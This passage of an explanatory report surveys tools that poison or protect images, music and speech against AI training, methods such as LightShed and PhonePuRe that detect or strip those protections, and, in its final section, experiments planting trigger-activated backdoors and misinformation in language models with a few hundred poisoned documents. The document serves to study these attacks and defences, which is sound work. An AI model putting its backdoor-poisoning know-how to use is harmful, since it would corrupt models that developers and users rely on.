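2. Given a new picture x, the network produces an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. For an unaltered picture, the estimate should be almost blank.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the estimate, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
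4. It subtracts the estimate from a flagged picture, leaving x − δ̂.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed all the clean ones. The best general-purpose filters that Nightshade's developers tried caught 47% and wrongly rejected 10% of clean pictures. At these rates, in the earlier example of 12,000 poisoned pictures among 600 million, LightShed would miss two or three poisoned pictures and the general-purpose filters would miss about 6,400. LightShed might still flag some clean pictures outside the test set, but even if it flagged one in 10,000, a developer would lose only 60,000 of the 600 million.

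The 99.98% figure measures detection, not how well a generator draws dogs after training on the cleaned pictures. The paper's abstract describes the removal as effective but gives no figure for it. The University of Cambridge, where Hanna Foerster works, goes further and says that LightShed restores a picture to its original form. LightShed subtracts an estimate, so the restored picture probably doesn't match the original exactly. But a developer who plans to discard altered pictures only needs to detect them.

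Combining several protection tools doesn't seem to help artists. Martin and colleagues write that LightShed still works when an artist combines protections, as Zakuga does, and when the pictures go through moderate processing afterwards. The LightShed project page offers the code only on request and for research, but a company could build its own version from the published description. Glaze and Nightshade would be obvious targets, since they have almost nine million downloads between them.

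If Nightshade's developers change the program, a trainer can download the new version and repeat the process. A private tool's changes would be harder to learn to remove because the trainer couldn't generate examples with it. But a private tool has few users, and Nightshade depends on many pictures that distort a concept in the same way. A private tool would therefore suit a large publisher better than thousands of independent illustrators.

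### Asking an ordinary image editor to remove the noise

By 2026, a trainer no longer needed a specialised cleaner to remove several kinds of protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to unmodified public image generators, including FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image".

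With open models such as FLUX, this works much like DiffPure, except that the model first compresses the picture into a grid of features, which discards some of the perturbation. The model then adds noise to the grid and removes it, guided by the instruction. The trainer can adjust how much noise is added.

The group ran eight case studies on six protection schemes, none of them Glaze or Nightshade. Some of the schemes were watermarks or defences against fake portraits. Three case studies used Mist, the scheme closest to what an illustrator would use.

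In the first of these, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 paintings by Van Gogh and used CLIP to classify the style of the generated pictures. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three predictions for 1.3% of pictures without cleaning, 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised method, and 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX. But he was the top prediction for only 4.1% of pictures after cleaning with FLUX. Stable Diffusion had also learned Van Gogh's style before the fine-tuning, so the test is weaker evidence about a living illustrator than Hönig and colleagues' comparison is.

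The other two used textual inversion on 100 cat pictures protected with Mist, and compared the general-purpose models with LightShed and with noise and upscaling. Fifteen people judged the results. More than 80% of the time, they rated pictures made after cleaning with GPT-4o as better depictions of a cat than pictures made from unprotected originals. With LightShed, they preferred the pictures made from unprotected originals more than 85% of the time, even though LightShed's developers had supplied a model trained for Mist.

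Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. This conclusion warrants some caution because the study found no significant difference in quality between results from unprotected pictures and results from uncleaned Mist pictures. Either Mist had little effect in this test or there were too few judges to detect it. LightShed might have damaged the pictures while cleaning them. The result doesn't measure LightShed's accuracy on Nightshade, but it shows that subtracting a learned perturbation can give poor results.

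Another case study used SIREN, which adds a faint mark designed to survive fine-tuning, so that an artist can prove that somebody trained on her work. After the group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 819 marked pictures of Pokémon, a detector found the mark in all the generated pictures. When they cleaned the training pictures with FLUX first, the detector found the mark in 1.6% of the generated pictures.

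Larger and newer models generally removed the perturbations better. If this continues, trainers will get better at removing older perturbations as image generators improve.

Hönig, Pleimling, Zhao and their colleagues edited pictures, searched for an artificial word or fine-tuned an existing model on a small set. None of them trained a base model on cleaned pictures, which is the kind of training Nightshade targets. Their results apply most directly to Glaze, which is used against the same kind of small-scale imitator. For Nightshade, the case that removal works rests on LightShed's detection rate and an inference from results on other tools. The inference is reasonable because Nightshade and Glaze rely on nearly the same optimisation, but someone still needs to test it by training a generator on cleaned Nightshade pictures and checking whether it draws a dog when prompted for one.

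### Perturbations designed to resist cleaning

Most cleaners remove fine detail that looks unnatural, and the usual perturbations consist largely of such detail. BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation before adding it to the picture. A separate program divides the picture into regions, such as sky, fur and grass, and BlurGuard chooses how strongly to blur the perturbation in each one:

published picture = x + the sum over regions r of Mᵣ · blur(δ, σᵣ)

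Mᵣ selects the pixels in region r, and σᵣ sets the strength of the blur there. The program chooses these strengths to keep the altered picture's mix of coarse and fine detail close to the original's. It then adjusts δ to mislead the feature extractor as much as possible after blurring. This takes about 31 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, about the same as Mist.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard on 80 photographs from ImageNet, which they edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They cleaned every protected picture with seven methods, including JPEG, DiffPure and noise with upscaling, and counted only the lowest score for each picture. The scores below are FID, and a higher number means that the protection disrupted the edits more:

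| Protection | Share of effect kept | Before cleaning | After the most effective cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 93% | 116 | 108 |
| SDS | 48% | 189 | 91 |
| PhotoGuard | 46% | 202 | 92 |
| Mist | 39% | 234 | 91 |
| AdvDM | 38% | 256 | 98 |

BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect, but its effect was much smaller to begin with. After cleaning, it disrupted edits about 10% more than AdvDM, the next best. Combining the blurring with Mist's method of computing the perturbation gave a larger improvement, scoring 138 after cleaning, compared with 91 for Mist alone.

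This is good evidence that coarser perturbations survive existing cleaners better. But artists still have to release their images before trainers respond. All seven cleaners predate BlurGuard, and a trainer could use BlurGuard's public code to build a LightShed-style detector. The main tests also measured disruption to image editing, which is easier to achieve than teaching a generator a specific error. It is still unknown whether a blurred version of Nightshade's perturbation would make a generator produce cats when prompted for dogs.

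Pleimling and colleagues found a similar advantage in VINE, a watermark made of coarse patterns. FLUX reduced its detection rate only from 100% to 87.8%. But VINE puts much of its pattern near the edges of each picture, and when the researchers cropped away 0.7% of the picture, detection fell to 6.6%.

AntiPure takes the opposite approach and attacks the purifier, trying to make it produce a flawed picture so that the imitator fine-tunes on the flaws. Yang and colleagues first considered computing a perturbation that would survive purification and still mislead the imitator's model. They rejected this as impractical because a program would have to trace each pixel's effect through every step of the purifier, and the purifier's output is too random to preserve such fine changes.

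The purifier is difficult to attack for three reasons. The type that Yang and colleagues studied works directly on pixels, so it has no feature extractor to disrupt. The imitator doesn't train it on the artist's pictures, so the artist can't corrupt its training. It also starts from a picture covered in noise and forms the large shapes first, so the artist can affect only fine detail. AntiPure therefore disturbs fine detail in small patches and makes it harder for the purifier to estimate how much noise remains.

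Yang and colleagues report that AntiPure distorts an imitator's results more than earlier protections do when the imitator purifies the pictures before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that it can't change the structure of what the model draws, so it could leave tell-tale flaws in imitations of Zakuga's style but couldn't make a generator draw a cat when asked for a dog. They call it a diagnostic method and present it as an addition to other protections. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) also claim that perturbations aimed at the generator's middle layers resist purification better.

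Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen two existing protections by including their own cleaner in the program that computes the perturbation. The cleaner still defeated UnGANable, a defence against fake portraits, on 83% of the strengthened pictures, though the test had only 17. It also reduced detection of SIREN's strengthened mark from 99% to zero.

### What would it cost to clean a whole dataset?

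An imitator can clean 18 pictures in minutes. Cleaning every picture in a large dataset is a different matter. Zhao and colleagues measured about 1 minute per picture for EditorClean, 3 for GrIDPure and 12 for IMPRESS, an older purifier that adjusts each picture repeatedly. The estimates below multiply those times by $4 an hour, the rate implied by Nightshade's developers' estimate for training Stable Diffusion:

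| Pictures to clean | EditorClean | GrIDPure | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (only the poisoned ones) | $800 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| 103.8 million (the size of MONET) | $6.9 million | $21 million | $83 million |
| 1 billion | $67 million | $200 million | $800 million |

These figures are probably too high, because Zhao and colleagues timed the methods on a consumer graphics card that is slower and cheaper to rent than current data-centre hardware. Still, it would make little sense to run a purifier on a billion pictures to remove a few thousand perturbations.

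A developer with a good detector doesn't need to clean every picture, only the ones it flags. If the detector took a hundredth of a second per picture, checking a billion would take about 2,800 hours and cost around $11,000. The cost of cleaning therefore protects artists mainly from tools that can't detect which pictures are altered, and offers little protection from a tool like LightShed.

The developer could also make the feature extractor less sensitive to small changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a second method, VAE-Trans. They copied an existing extractor, E, and trained the copy, Ẽ, to give a noisy picture the same features that E gives the clean one:

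minimise over Ẽ: (1/d) · ‖Ẽ(x + η) − E(x)‖²

Here η is random noise and d is the number of features. This process, which took about an hour, trains the extractor to ignore the kind of small change that Nightshade relies on. Since a developer has to run every picture through an extractor anyway, using the altered one adds almost no computation.

For pictures protected with Mist, VAE-Trans reduced the FID of edits from 72 to 34, compared with 30 for EditorClean. Zhao and colleagues did not report using VAE-Trans to train a generator. Random noise is also a weaker test than a perturbation computed to mislead the new extractor. An artist could compute such a perturbation only if the developer published that extractor before she posted her picture.

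### Is a discarded picture a win for the artist?

Better detection strengthens Shan's argument that filtering is a partial win for artists. A perturbation that a detector recognises 99.98% of the time works as a do-not-train label, and because it is part of the picture, websites and downloaders can't remove it as easily as a written notice.

The argument is convincing for an artist who mainly wants her pictures left out of a large base model. In the dog example, the developer would lose very little by discarding the 12,000 poisoned pictures. Cleaning them would cost about $800 on the estimate above and might leave some of the poison, so a cautious developer would probably throw them away.

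Poisoning is much weaker as a deterrent, because a company that can check its pictures for $11,000 and lose only a little data wouldn't be persuaded to pay for licences instead. Someone who publishes poisoned pictures to damage a model gains nothing if the developer discards them.

The argument fails when the trainer needs those particular pictures. Someone who wants to imitate Zakuga can't replace her illustrations with another artist's. The imitator would clean them instead of discarding them, and Hönig and colleagues' results suggest that the imitation would then be nearly as good as one based on unprotected work. A company might also clean pictures of a character that only one studio draws, or illustrations in general if so many artists used Nightshade that discarding their pictures left a noticeable gap.

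An artist usually can't find out whether a company discarded her picture or cleaned it and trained on it, because the company's image generator may draw normal dogs in either case.

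## Can music and speech recordings be poisoned?

In small experiments, researchers have altered recordings so that a model learns little from them. No published experiment appears to show that a small share of altered recordings makes a large music or speech model worse for its other users. Nightshade attempts this with pictures, but most audio tools don't attempt it with sound. Some make one person's recordings hard to learn from, and others mislead an already trained voice-cloning system that never trains on them.

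### How a perturbation stays inaudible

A loud sound hides fainter sounds close to it in pitch and time, an effect called auditory masking. A loud guitar note at 1,000 hertz can hide a much fainter tone at 1,100 hertz, even if the tone starts a fraction of a second after the note stops.

To use this effect, *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) first converts a recording into a spectrogram, in which each cell covers 32 milliseconds and a band about 31 hertz wide. A mathematical model of human hearing then calculates the level below which neighbouring sounds would mask each cell. The program may change a cell that is below this threshold as long as the cell stays below it. In the strictest setting, it leaves all other cells unchanged. It computes the perturbation in 80 steps, and after each step it resets any value that exceeds the limit to the limit.

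Xu's main tests used a looser setting that also allowed small changes to the audible cells, so the perturbations were not completely masked.

### Music

HarmonyCloak, from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville and Lehigh University, applies the idea of unlearnable examples to instrumental music. Many music generators predict the next piece of a track from the pieces before it, as a language model predicts the next token. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives HarmonyCloak's objective, which in simplified form is:

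minimise over θ and δ: −Σ log p(next piece | earlier pieces + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation and ε is its limit. An error close to zero leaves the model little to learn about the track's structure and style, as with unlearnable pictures.

New Atlas' *HarmonyCloak slips silent poison into music to corrupt AI copies* describes a demonstration with MusicLM, a music generator. When prompted for an indie rock track after training on clean music, MusicLM produced something bland but usable. After training on the same music with HarmonyCloak's noise added, it produced what the article calls a mess of random noise. The article presents one pair of clips and doesn't report the number of tracks or any listening test.

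The noisy clip is weak evidence that HarmonyCloak could ruin a model trained mostly on ordinary music, because the model in the demonstration presumably learned only from protected music. Unlearnable pictures also ruined a classifier, but most of the damage disappeared once some of the training pictures were clean. If music behaves the same way, a few cloaked albums among millions of ordinary tracks would leave a generator about as good as if the albums were missing. HarmonyCloak is therefore best understood as a way to withdraw one's own music from training.

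The musician Benn Jordan claims more for Poisonify, which he presented in a video in April 2025. *Sabotaging AI music with sick beats* quotes him as saying that it makes music untrainable and "threatens to degrade the entire model". According to the music-technology site CDM, Poisonify attacks instrument classification, so that software mistakes one instrument for another. This could plausibly corrupt a generator in training. A developer needs text descriptions of millions of tracks and may get them from an automatic tagger. If the tagger labels a piano as a harmonica, the generator trains on the wrong label, even if the musician described the track truthfully.

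But that is an argument rather than an experimental result. yewknee's *Poison-pilling Music Files* (2025) reports that the video shows several examples of machines misinterpreting altered songs, which demonstrates an effect on models that are already trained. To show that Poisonify degrades a generator, researchers would have to train one on a mix of altered and ordinary tracks and compare it with one trained only on ordinary tracks. CDM calls Poisonify a proof of concept that is "not ready for prime time yet", because it needs high-end graphics processors and a lot of electricity and time.

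A service called Poison Pill offers similar "adversarial noise" to independent musicians. MusicRadar quotes its aim of protecting 20% of independent music to get AI companies to negotiate licences. Nobody appears to have measured how much music would need to be poisoned, though 20% is well above the roughly 2% that Nightshade needed for a concept.

*Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, a 2024 paper, reports that faint echoes in training audio can carry over into a trained model. The echoes work as a watermark, which could help a musician prove that somebody used her recordings, but they aren't meant to make the model worse.

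### Misleading a finished voice cloner

Many voice-cloning systems need only a few seconds of someone's speech. A speaker encoder turns the clip into a list of numbers describing the voice, and the system then reads any text in that voice. The system's weights don't change, so altering the clip to fool it is evasion, although news reports often group it with poisoning.

AntiFake, from Washington University in St. Louis, works this way. Its code repository, WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake*, explains that the program picks another speaker as a target, partly by comparing voices numerically and partly from human judgements of how they sound. It then alters the recording so that the encoder hears something close to the target. Silence-the-Mimic does much the same:

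minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖₁ + 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y))

E is the speaker encoder, x is the recording to protect, and y is a recording of the target speaker. The first term is the total difference between the two lists of numbers, and the rest is smaller when they point in similar directions. Nightshade moves a dog's features towards a cat's in the same way, but here nobody trains on the result. The fraudster gets a clone that sounds like the wrong person.

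Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) tested *AntiFake* on five speech synthesizers and reported that the protection worked over 95% of the time, even on synthesizers they had not used to compute the perturbation. Later tests by other groups gave lower figures. Xu protected five sentences from each of 100 speakers, cloned the voices with four open models, and tested whether speaker verifiers, programs that check whether two recordings come from the same person, would reject the clones. One verifier rejected 51% to 80% of the clones made from recordings protected with AntiFake, depending on the cloning model. The same verifier rejected 96% or more of the clones made from recordings protected with Silence-the-Mimic for three of the models, and 68% for the fourth.

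Part of the disagreement comes from how much damage to the sound each researcher accepts. Xu had adjusted AntiFake to balance protection against quality. With settings that favoured protection, the verifiers rejected at least 90% of clones from every model, but the recordings' predicted quality fell to between 1.1 and 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 5. Silence-the-Mimic's recordings scored 2.9 to 3.8. A neural network predicted all these scores, and Xu ran no listening test.

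The commercial service ElevenLabs was a harder test because neither tool could use its encoder. Verifiers rejected 82% of its clones with AntiFake and 72% with Silence-the-Mimic. Silence-the-Mimic again sounded better, scoring 3.4 against AntiFake's 2.3.

### Speech that is hard to learn from

A cloner can also fine-tune a speech model on several minutes of someone's voice, which usually gives a better imitation. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) proposed "unlearnable audio" as a defense. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further, aiming to spoil the clone's quality as well as its resemblance to the speaker, since a fraudster can still use a clear voice that belongs to nobody in particular.

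Speech models usually learn by reducing several errors at once. One that Zhang and colleagues studied has eight in its main part, and some of them, such as the error in the length of each sound, can't be reduced by altering the recording. The group chose one error that most speech models share, the difference between the spectrograms of the model's output and the real recording. SafeSpeech looks for a perturbation that minimises:

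(difference between output and protected recording) + 10 · (difference between output and random noise) + 0.05 · (audible damage)

The first term in SafeSpeech's objective leaves the model little to learn, as in HarmonyCloak. The second pushes the model towards producing noise. The third keeps the published recording intelligible. SafeSpeech can change each sample by up to 8/255 of the maximum, or about 1,000 steps in a 16-bit recording, whereas changing only the lowest bit moves a sample by one step.

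The group computed the perturbation with one model, then fine-tuned five models on the protected speech of a single reader. The table gives the range across the five. A similarity above 0.25 counts as a successful clone, and a speech recogniser counted the wrong words. (It got 16% wrong on the real recordings, and the figure can pass 100% when it hears extra words.)

| Training recordings | Similarity to the real voice | Words wrong |
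|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.47 to 0.67 | 20% to 31% |
| With random noise | 0.31 to 0.49 | 24% to 50% |
| AntiFake | 0.09 to 0.25 | 43% to 98% |
| SafeSpeech | −0.01 to 0.20 | 58% to 102% |

SafeSpeech clearly did better than random noise. Zhang and colleagues write that tools like AntiFake can't withstand fine-tuning, but in their own results AntiFake lowered the similarity to about the threshold or below. SafeSpeech's main advantage was that it also made the speech unintelligible.

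The protection was less thorough with 18 speakers. Two of the five models still reached an average similarity of about 0.27, and one of them, StyleTTS 2, got only 17% of words wrong. In the group's user study, most participants said the clones of protected speech would not deceive them.

Zhang and colleagues state that SafeSpeech is meant to protect recordings, not to degrade the model, and that its perturbation should leave unprotected speech unaffected. Even if it works perfectly, a speech company's other customers would not notice a difference.

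### Compression, resampling and purification

Publishing a recording as an MP3 can remove a well-masked perturbation, because the encoder rounds most coarsely where the perturbation sits. A perturbation that survives is probably larger than the rounding in at least some places. New Atlas reports that HarmonyCloak's noise still works after MP3 compression when it targets one specific model, but gives no bit rate or score. It also describes a second setting that is said to cover a range of models, including future ones, though nobody can test it on future models yet.

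Xu's tests included other ordinary processing, but not MP3. With one cloning model, a verifier rejected 99% of clones before processing and almost 100% after each sample was rounded to 8 bits, which wipes out the low-order bits. Resampling to 8,000 samples per second and back lowered the figure to 96%. Filtering out low and high frequencies, or rebuilding the sound from a coarse spectrogram, lowered it to about 91%.

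Purification works much better for the attacker. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) protected five sentences from each of 25 speakers with three tools, cleaned the recordings, and cloned the voices with up to six systems. The first stage of their cleaner, PhonePuRe, adds noise to the recording and removes it with a diffusion model, as DiffPure does with pictures. This takes out much of the perturbation but muffles the voice. The second stage restores the detail, guided by a transcript, which it can rely on because these perturbations disguise who is speaking, not what they say. Fan and colleagues trained the second stage only on ordinary speech, using recordings from before and after they went through the first stage, so an attacker doesn't need to know which tool the speaker used.

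The table shows how often verifiers accepted the clones as the real speaker. Each range covers two verifiers, and AudioPure is an earlier cleaner.

| Protection | Not cleaned | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% to 16% | 40% to 45% | 66% to 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73% to 78% | 75% to 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66% to 71% | 72% to 83% |

Two cleaners based on simpler operations, such as filtering, compression and smoothing, hardly helped against AntiFake. In a listening test, 20 people each compared 40 pairs of recordings, and clones made from cleaned speech sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected speech. The group also computed a perturbation with full knowledge of PhonePuRe, though they only approximated its effect. After cleaning, a verifier still accepted over 80% of the clones.

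*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It tested 18 open voice-cloning models on speech protected by several tools, and SafeSpeech's method was among the most effective. Even after the recordings were cleaned with Demucs, the clones were usually still noticeably worse than clones of unprotected speech. But Demucs was designed to remove background noise and echoes, not computed perturbations, and the two studies tested different protections. Together they suggest that an off-the-shelf noise remover isn't enough to undo the protection but a purpose-built cleaner often is, at least against AntiFake and similar tools. PhonePuRe hasn't been tested against SafeSpeech.

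HarmonyCloak's developers argue, according to New Atlas, that its changes are hard to remove because they differ for every song, so a company would need the settings used on each track. PhonePuRe cleans speech without such settings, and LightShed does the same for images altered by Nightshade, whose changes also differ from picture to picture. A similar cleaner for music seems possible, though nobody appears to have published one that defeats HarmonyCloak.

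### How does the evidence compare with that for pictures?

The evidence that poisoning affects training is weaker for audio than for images. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on an image generator trained from scratch and on three large existing ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned speech models on recordings of one reader, or on about 1,400 recordings by 18 people. Fan, Xu, Jin and their colleagues trained no cloning models. None of these speech studies tested whether a few altered recordings could teach a large model a chosen error, such as playing a harmonica when a user asks for a piano.

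The audio evidence is broader for misleading finished systems. RVCBench alone covers 18 models, and Xu's tests include a commercial service. This evidence is most useful to someone worried about fraud, and is little help in predicting what a music company's next generator will learn.

Processing time varies widely. On a data-centre graphics processor, Silence-the-Mimic took 1 to 4 seconds per sentence, and AntiFake took 38 to 58 at its official settings. By comparison, Nightshade took 94 seconds per picture on its developers' graphics card. SafeSpeech takes about 11 seconds to compute a perturbation for one speaker and can then keep applying it as the person talks. If each sentence lasts four seconds, protecting a ten-hour audiobook would take roughly 3 to 10 hours of processing with Silence-the-Mimic, or 95 to 145 with AntiFake.

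## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a language model?

In laboratory tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). No published experiment appears to show that so few documents can make a model worse for people who never type the trigger.

Poison in text is usually visible because text has no harmless low-order bits in which to hide a change. Flipping the last bit of a stored letter turns it into a different character, such as "b" (01100010) into "c" (01100011), so a writer has to change the words themselves.

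### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure the poison in a language model's training data as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in most of their experiments. For a large model, that is far more text than most attackers could publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. The group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion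 tokens. The group also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text three times with each number of poisoned documents: 100, 250 and 500.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

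The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to each token in the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

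With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model had required poisoning 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

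Earlier results from Zhang and colleagues, who trained every model on 100 billion tokens, fit this threshold. A similar gibberish attack was clearly effective when at least 0.001% of the tokens (1 million) were poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (100,000). In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

The number barely changes, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the larger amount of clean text. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when the group changed the amount of clean text but not the model's size.

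### Does the number hold for other behaviour?

Souly and colleagues also taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They took a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued training it with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

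The attack sometimes took far more than 250 poisoned examples. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the weights once per batch. When the researchers used batches made entirely of poison, with 1,024 examples in each, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to switch languages reliably. The number was about the same whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining. Packing poison into a few batches seems to waste much of it, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poison from the web would normally be spread much more thinly.

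The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the same switch to German using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. All three needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%. The group fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards 0 and the success rate approaches 1. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The group warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

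The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, it took 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a fixed number of poisoned examples always works, since the result can depend on the batch size and on what the clean data contains. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, again to make a trigger produce German. With batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, none of the nine runs learned the behaviour. With batches of 128 or 256, four of the six runs did, although the highest rate of German answers was only 30%. The clean examples were sequences of numbers, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced all of them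 with general instructions.

No published pretraining test appears to go beyond 13 billion parameters. Commercial developers train larger models on trillions of tokens, so 250 documents would make up an even smaller share of their data. The trend across the four model sizes suggests that the attack might still work, but that is an extrapolation. The experiment also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they didn't have to pass the filters that a web page would.

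### Without the trigger, the models behaved normally

Souly and colleagues' poisoned models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. Their poisoned version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The attacker in the experiment wanted this, because a backdoor is harder to find if the model otherwise works well. Like the backdoors in image models, it is little use to someone who wants to spoil a chatbot for ordinary customers, since the chatbot would still name Canberra as the capital of Australia. Poison Fountain, the campaign that gives websites corrupted text for crawlers, cites the 250-document result, but the experiment did not show that so few documents can make a model worse in general or make it answer ordinary questions wrongly.

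### Why a common fact should be harder to change

A likely explanation for the small number is that a rare trigger has no competition. Suppose a model simply learned how often each word follows a phrase. If N clean sentences name Canberra as the capital of Australia and k poisoned ones name Sydney, the model's probability for Sydney would be:

p = k / (N + k)

With 100,000 clean sentences, 250 poisoned ones would give Sydney a probability of about 0.25%. An attacker would need 100,000 poisoned sentences to raise it to 50%. If the developer doubled the size of the dataset, the number of clean sentences would roughly double, and so would the number of poisoned ones required.

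For an invented trigger, N is zero. The poisoned documents are the only evidence of what follows the trigger, so p is 1 no matter how much other text the developer adds.

This formula comes from an argument rather than an experiment, and it is too simple. It implies that one poisoned document would be enough to teach a model a new trigger, but 100 documents failed, so a model also needs some repetition. Real models also generalise across different wordings. An attacker might change the answer to one style of question and leave the fact intact everywhere else.

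Image generators provide some support for the argument, since Nightshade's developers found that the number of poisoned images had to equal about 2% of the number of clean images of a concept. For text, the obvious test would be to keep the number of false statements fixed and vary the number of true ones. Nobody appears to have published one, but three studies of errors that need no trigger provide indirect evidence.

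### Tests with false and biased statements

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of a training set with medical misinformation. In the experiment with the least poison, they replaced 0.001% of the tokens with false claims about vaccines. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% and the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

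*Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* reports that this took 2,000 articles, which ChatGPT wrote for $5. *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* adds that the training data mentioned each of the study's 60 medical topics well over 200,000 times on average. If vaccines were a typical topic, there was about one added false article for every 100 existing mentions.

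So harm became measurable on a common subject even though false statements were far outnumbered by true ones. But the model became only somewhat more likely to give harmful answers about vaccines, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger reliably produced gibberish. Ordinary web text already contains false claims about vaccines, so the poison may have reinforced errors that the model had partly learned. There are probably fewer such errors to reinforce for a much less disputed fact, such as the capital of Australia.

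Alber and colleagues assumed that the amount of poison has to grow in proportion to the dataset. They calculated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as in their own experiment, and would cost under $100. If a fixed number were enough for medical misinformation too, the attack would need only 2,000. Their experiment doesn't show which assumption is right.

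Zhang and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences and beliefs for every user. They wrote questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether Mont Blanc or Everest is taller. The poisoned dialogues always favoured one chosen product or the false answer. After training, they gave each model new questions on the same pairs and compared the probabilities it assigned to two prepared answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer the attack favoured was more probable.

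Models of all five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, shifted towards the chosen answers. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the largest model answered no and gave invented areas for both states, although Texas is over 60% larger. This shows that poison can override at least some well-known facts without a trigger. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens. That is about 1 million tokens per pair, more than twice as much as Souly and colleagues used in their whole attack.

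Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran a similar test with less poison. They tried to make models prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna, with a separate model for each pair. The poison consisted of short questions and answers, like those in a website's comments. The next table sets the three studies side by side. For Graf and colleagues, it shows the change in how often the model preferred the chosen company, in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size:

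| Study | Poisoned share of tokens | Models | What the researchers measured | Result before fine-tuning | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% | Trained on about 100 billion tokens (calculated) | Harmful completions about vaccines | Up 4.8% | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1%, across 100 pairs | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | More probable of two prepared answers | | Consistent shift towards the chosen answer |
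| Graf and colleagues | 0.001%, on one pair | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | More probable of two prepared answers | Up 3 to 11 points | Up 2 to 4 points |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.1%, on one pair | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | More probable of two prepared answers | Up 19 to 21 points | Up 1 to 7 points |

Graf and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of the competition argument. They gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to calculate how many poisoned tokens each one received and compare models that received nearly the same number:

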